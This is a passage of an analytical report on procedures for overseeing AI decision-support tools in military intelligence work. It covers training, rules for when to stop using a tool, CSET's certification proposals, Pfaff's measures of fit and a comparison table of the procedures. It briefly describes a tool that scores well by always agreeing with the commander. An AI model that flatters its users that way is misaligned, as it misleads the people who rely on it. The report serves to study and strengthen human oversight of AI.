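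In devil's advocacy, a colleague argues that the accepted conclusion is wrong. For an AI output, she might argue that the imagery is false and list what the team would expect to see if it were. Srinivasan and Thomason's AI did something roughly similar when it gave reasons against an answer, though a team doesn't have to answer software as it would a colleague. Those reasons helped most when the AI gave them selectively, which suggests keeping devil's advocacy for conclusions that everyone has accepted quickly. It takes a few hours of an experienced analyst's time, and sometimes she will talk the team out of a correct conclusion.

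### Training

Training could teach analysts where a tool fails, how to check it and how good their own judgement is. Expertise alone is not enough to prevent errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and laypeople AI suggestions about tutoring decisions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. Both groups did worse with wrong suggestions than people without AI.

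The evidence on training is mixed. The study of West Point cadets didn't test training. In Li and colleagues' study, participants learned to recognise an overconfident AI but then rejected more of its correct suggestions. The hospital's phishing training had little effect. There is also little research on how analysts would use what they learn. Dreslin and Baweja found it still unclear how analysts use the uncertainty an AI system reports, and planned interviews to find out.

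A sensible training course would have analysts practise on the kind of material they normally work with, using known answers and a realistic mix of right and wrong AI outputs. The agency could then measure whether they follow fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. It would also need to repeat the test some months later and after any major change to the tool.

### When to stop using the tool

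A fallback rule states in advance when a unit stops using a tool and how it carries on without it. This should prevent people from continuing with a failing tool because they have a deadline and nobody wants to make the decision. Possible triggers include:

- a separate source contradicts a high-confidence output and nobody can explain why;
- security staff find an intrusion into the tool's data;
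- the tool is working in conditions that its testers never covered;
- the tool fails a routine check.

A routine check needs a threshold for when to stop using the tool. Suppose a tool's high-confidence outputs were right 95% of the time in testing. Each week the unit compares 20 of them with a separate source, and it stops using the tool if four or more are wrong. If accuracy has fallen to 70%, the check has an 89% chance of catching this in the first week. If accuracy is still 95%, the unit will stop using the tool by mistake about once every 63 weeks. A threshold of three would catch the decline sooner but cause more false stops. A weekly sample of 20 is unlikely to catch an attack on one airfield, so the rule also needs the other triggers.

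When a unit stops using a tool, it also loses the tool's correct outputs. The stopping rule should therefore specify the affected feed and leave unaffected tools in use. It should also specify who can restart the tool and what evidence they need, or the unit may never go back to a tool that works.

Working without the tool may be harder than the rule implies. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, cites a US Army corps that used AI to coordinate artillery and other strikes with a fire support staff of 20. The same work took many more people during the Iraq War. If the system fails, those 20 can't do all of that work by hand, so their fallback rule has to list which tasks they will drop.

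Pfaff cites the argument that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they would need to take over from it. Practising without the tool one day a month would take about 5% of an analyst's working days. That seems reasonable where a sudden loss of the tool would be serious, but a limited search found no trial showing how much practice is enough or whether units follow such rules under pressure.

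### What an organisation can require

An analyst can't set these rules alone. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has made five proposals for military units that use AI decision-support systems:

- Commanders should set the time, place and context in which people may use a system, and adjust its settings as risks change.
- Operators should learn its capabilities and limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
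- Units should have to renew their certification regularly.
- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, who spreads new information and reports incidents, much as safety officers do.
- These officers should record both system flaws and users' mistakes.

Limits on what AI may be used for might have helped most with the report about the Chinese ship. A rule could have let the analyst use a chatbot to summarise a manifest but required a specialist to decide what the cargo was for. CSET also distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A commander might reasonably let a system calculate where a shell will land but not predict whether an enemy will surrender. However, tight limits may deprive staff of useful help or lead them to use unapproved tools.

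Recurring certification makes sense because a unit that passed in March may have a new model, new staff and a different enemy by September. The test should cover the tool and its users together, and reliance drills could supply some of the evidence.

Incident records would show whether errors like the ship report are isolated. They would need to include how often people used each tool, because ten errors in 100 uses and ten in 100,000 call for different responses. People will hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. Responsible AI officers would need time and authority for this work, and both may be scarce given the Pentagon's unfilled posts in the same field. CSET's proposals resemble established safety practice, which counts in their favour, but they are not the results of a trial.

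### Pfaff's case against relying on past reliability

Most of these procedures assume that someone can eventually find out whether an output was right. Pfaff, a research professor at the US Army War College, argues that this is too narrow a basis for trust. If software labels a vehicle as a tank, a person can examine the image. But nobody can check in advance whether an AI-generated plan will work or whether an assessment of the enemy's intentions is true. Even the outcome may not show whether the output was right, since the best available plan may fail and another may succeed by coincidence.

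Pfaff adds that past performance gives little assurance in a new situation, and that a true output can still be useless. He would judge the whole arrangement of people, data and tools by how well it fits the environment it works in. In his example, armoured vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The staff suggest explanations, such as a feint or protection for hidden air defences, and look for radio signals or supply trucks that would support one of them. Pfaff wants to know whether the system helps people form and revise such explanations, and he proposes three measures of fit.

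| Measure | Main question | What Pfaff would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Does the system present the situation accurately and usefully? | Detail, resource use, flexibility, detection of anomalies, display of uncertainty, ease of understanding |
| Inferential fit | Does it help people form good explanations? | Plausibility, consistency with other knowledge, relevance to the situation, value for deciding what to do |
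| Output and adaptability fit | Do decisions improve as results come in? | Quality of decisions, response to feedback, ability to reconsider goals and options |

Staff would score these measures repeatedly and watch the trend. Some are easy to calculate. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of real anomalies that the system finds. If a system raises 20 alerts, 15 of them real, and misses 10 other anomalies, those shares are 75% and 60%, and the F1 score is 67%. Other measures, such as how well an explanation accounts for the evidence, depend on judgement.

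Pfaff is right that an AI's record of identifying tanks is little evidence of how well it can predict what a general will do. But his measures don't replace reliability. The F1 score measures past performance, and calculating it requires knowing which anomalies were real. Calibrated trust already depends on the task and the conditions, so part of his criticism applies only to people who use one overall accuracy figure.

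Deception is a more serious problem for his second measure. The false report about the Chinese ship seemed plausible and fitted what its readers expected, and an adversary will try to plant reports like it. Pfaff also values "cognitive resonance", other researchers' term for how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A tool that always agreed with the commander could score very well. He warns elsewhere that trusting outputs because they match experience can reinforce bias, so his measures would need to be paired with a test of whether the system ever correctly changes a commander's mind. He presents them as a partial framework, and nobody has yet shown that units with high scores make better decisions.

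### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Tested on intelligence analysts? | Tested with compromised data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Adopting a wrong output without thinking | Moderate for simple decisions, weak for written work | No | No |
| Tracing claims to sources | Fabrication, misreading, stale reports | Moderate when the source is short and at hand | No | No, only with invented text |
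| Checking through a separate channel | Planted documents, altered feeds, deceived sensors | Strong in theory, with the 1979 false alarm as a real case, but no trial | No | No |
| Confidence scores | Over- and under-reliance | Moderate while the scores are accurate | No | No, but one trial used misleading scores |
| Forced pauses | Hasty acceptance | Moderate for simple decisions | No | No |
| Questions put by the tool | Hasty acceptance | Weak and mixed | No | No |
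| Aids that respond to trust | Over- and under-reliance | Moderate, from small groups of laypeople and doctors | No | No |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Fixing on one explanation | Trials found no gain in the quality of probability estimates | Yes, but without AI | No, but one trial used unreliable sources |
| Devil's advocacy | Accepting a conclusion too quickly | Weak, by analogy with reasons that an AI gave against its own answers | No | No |
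| Training | Over- and under-reliance | Weak and mixed | No | No |
| Fallback rules | Continuing to use a failing tool | No trial | No | No |
| CSET's proposals | Use outside tested limits, repeated mistakes | No trial, but similar to existing safety practice | No | No |
| Pfaff's measures of fit | Trusting a tool in situations its record doesn't cover | No trial | No | No |
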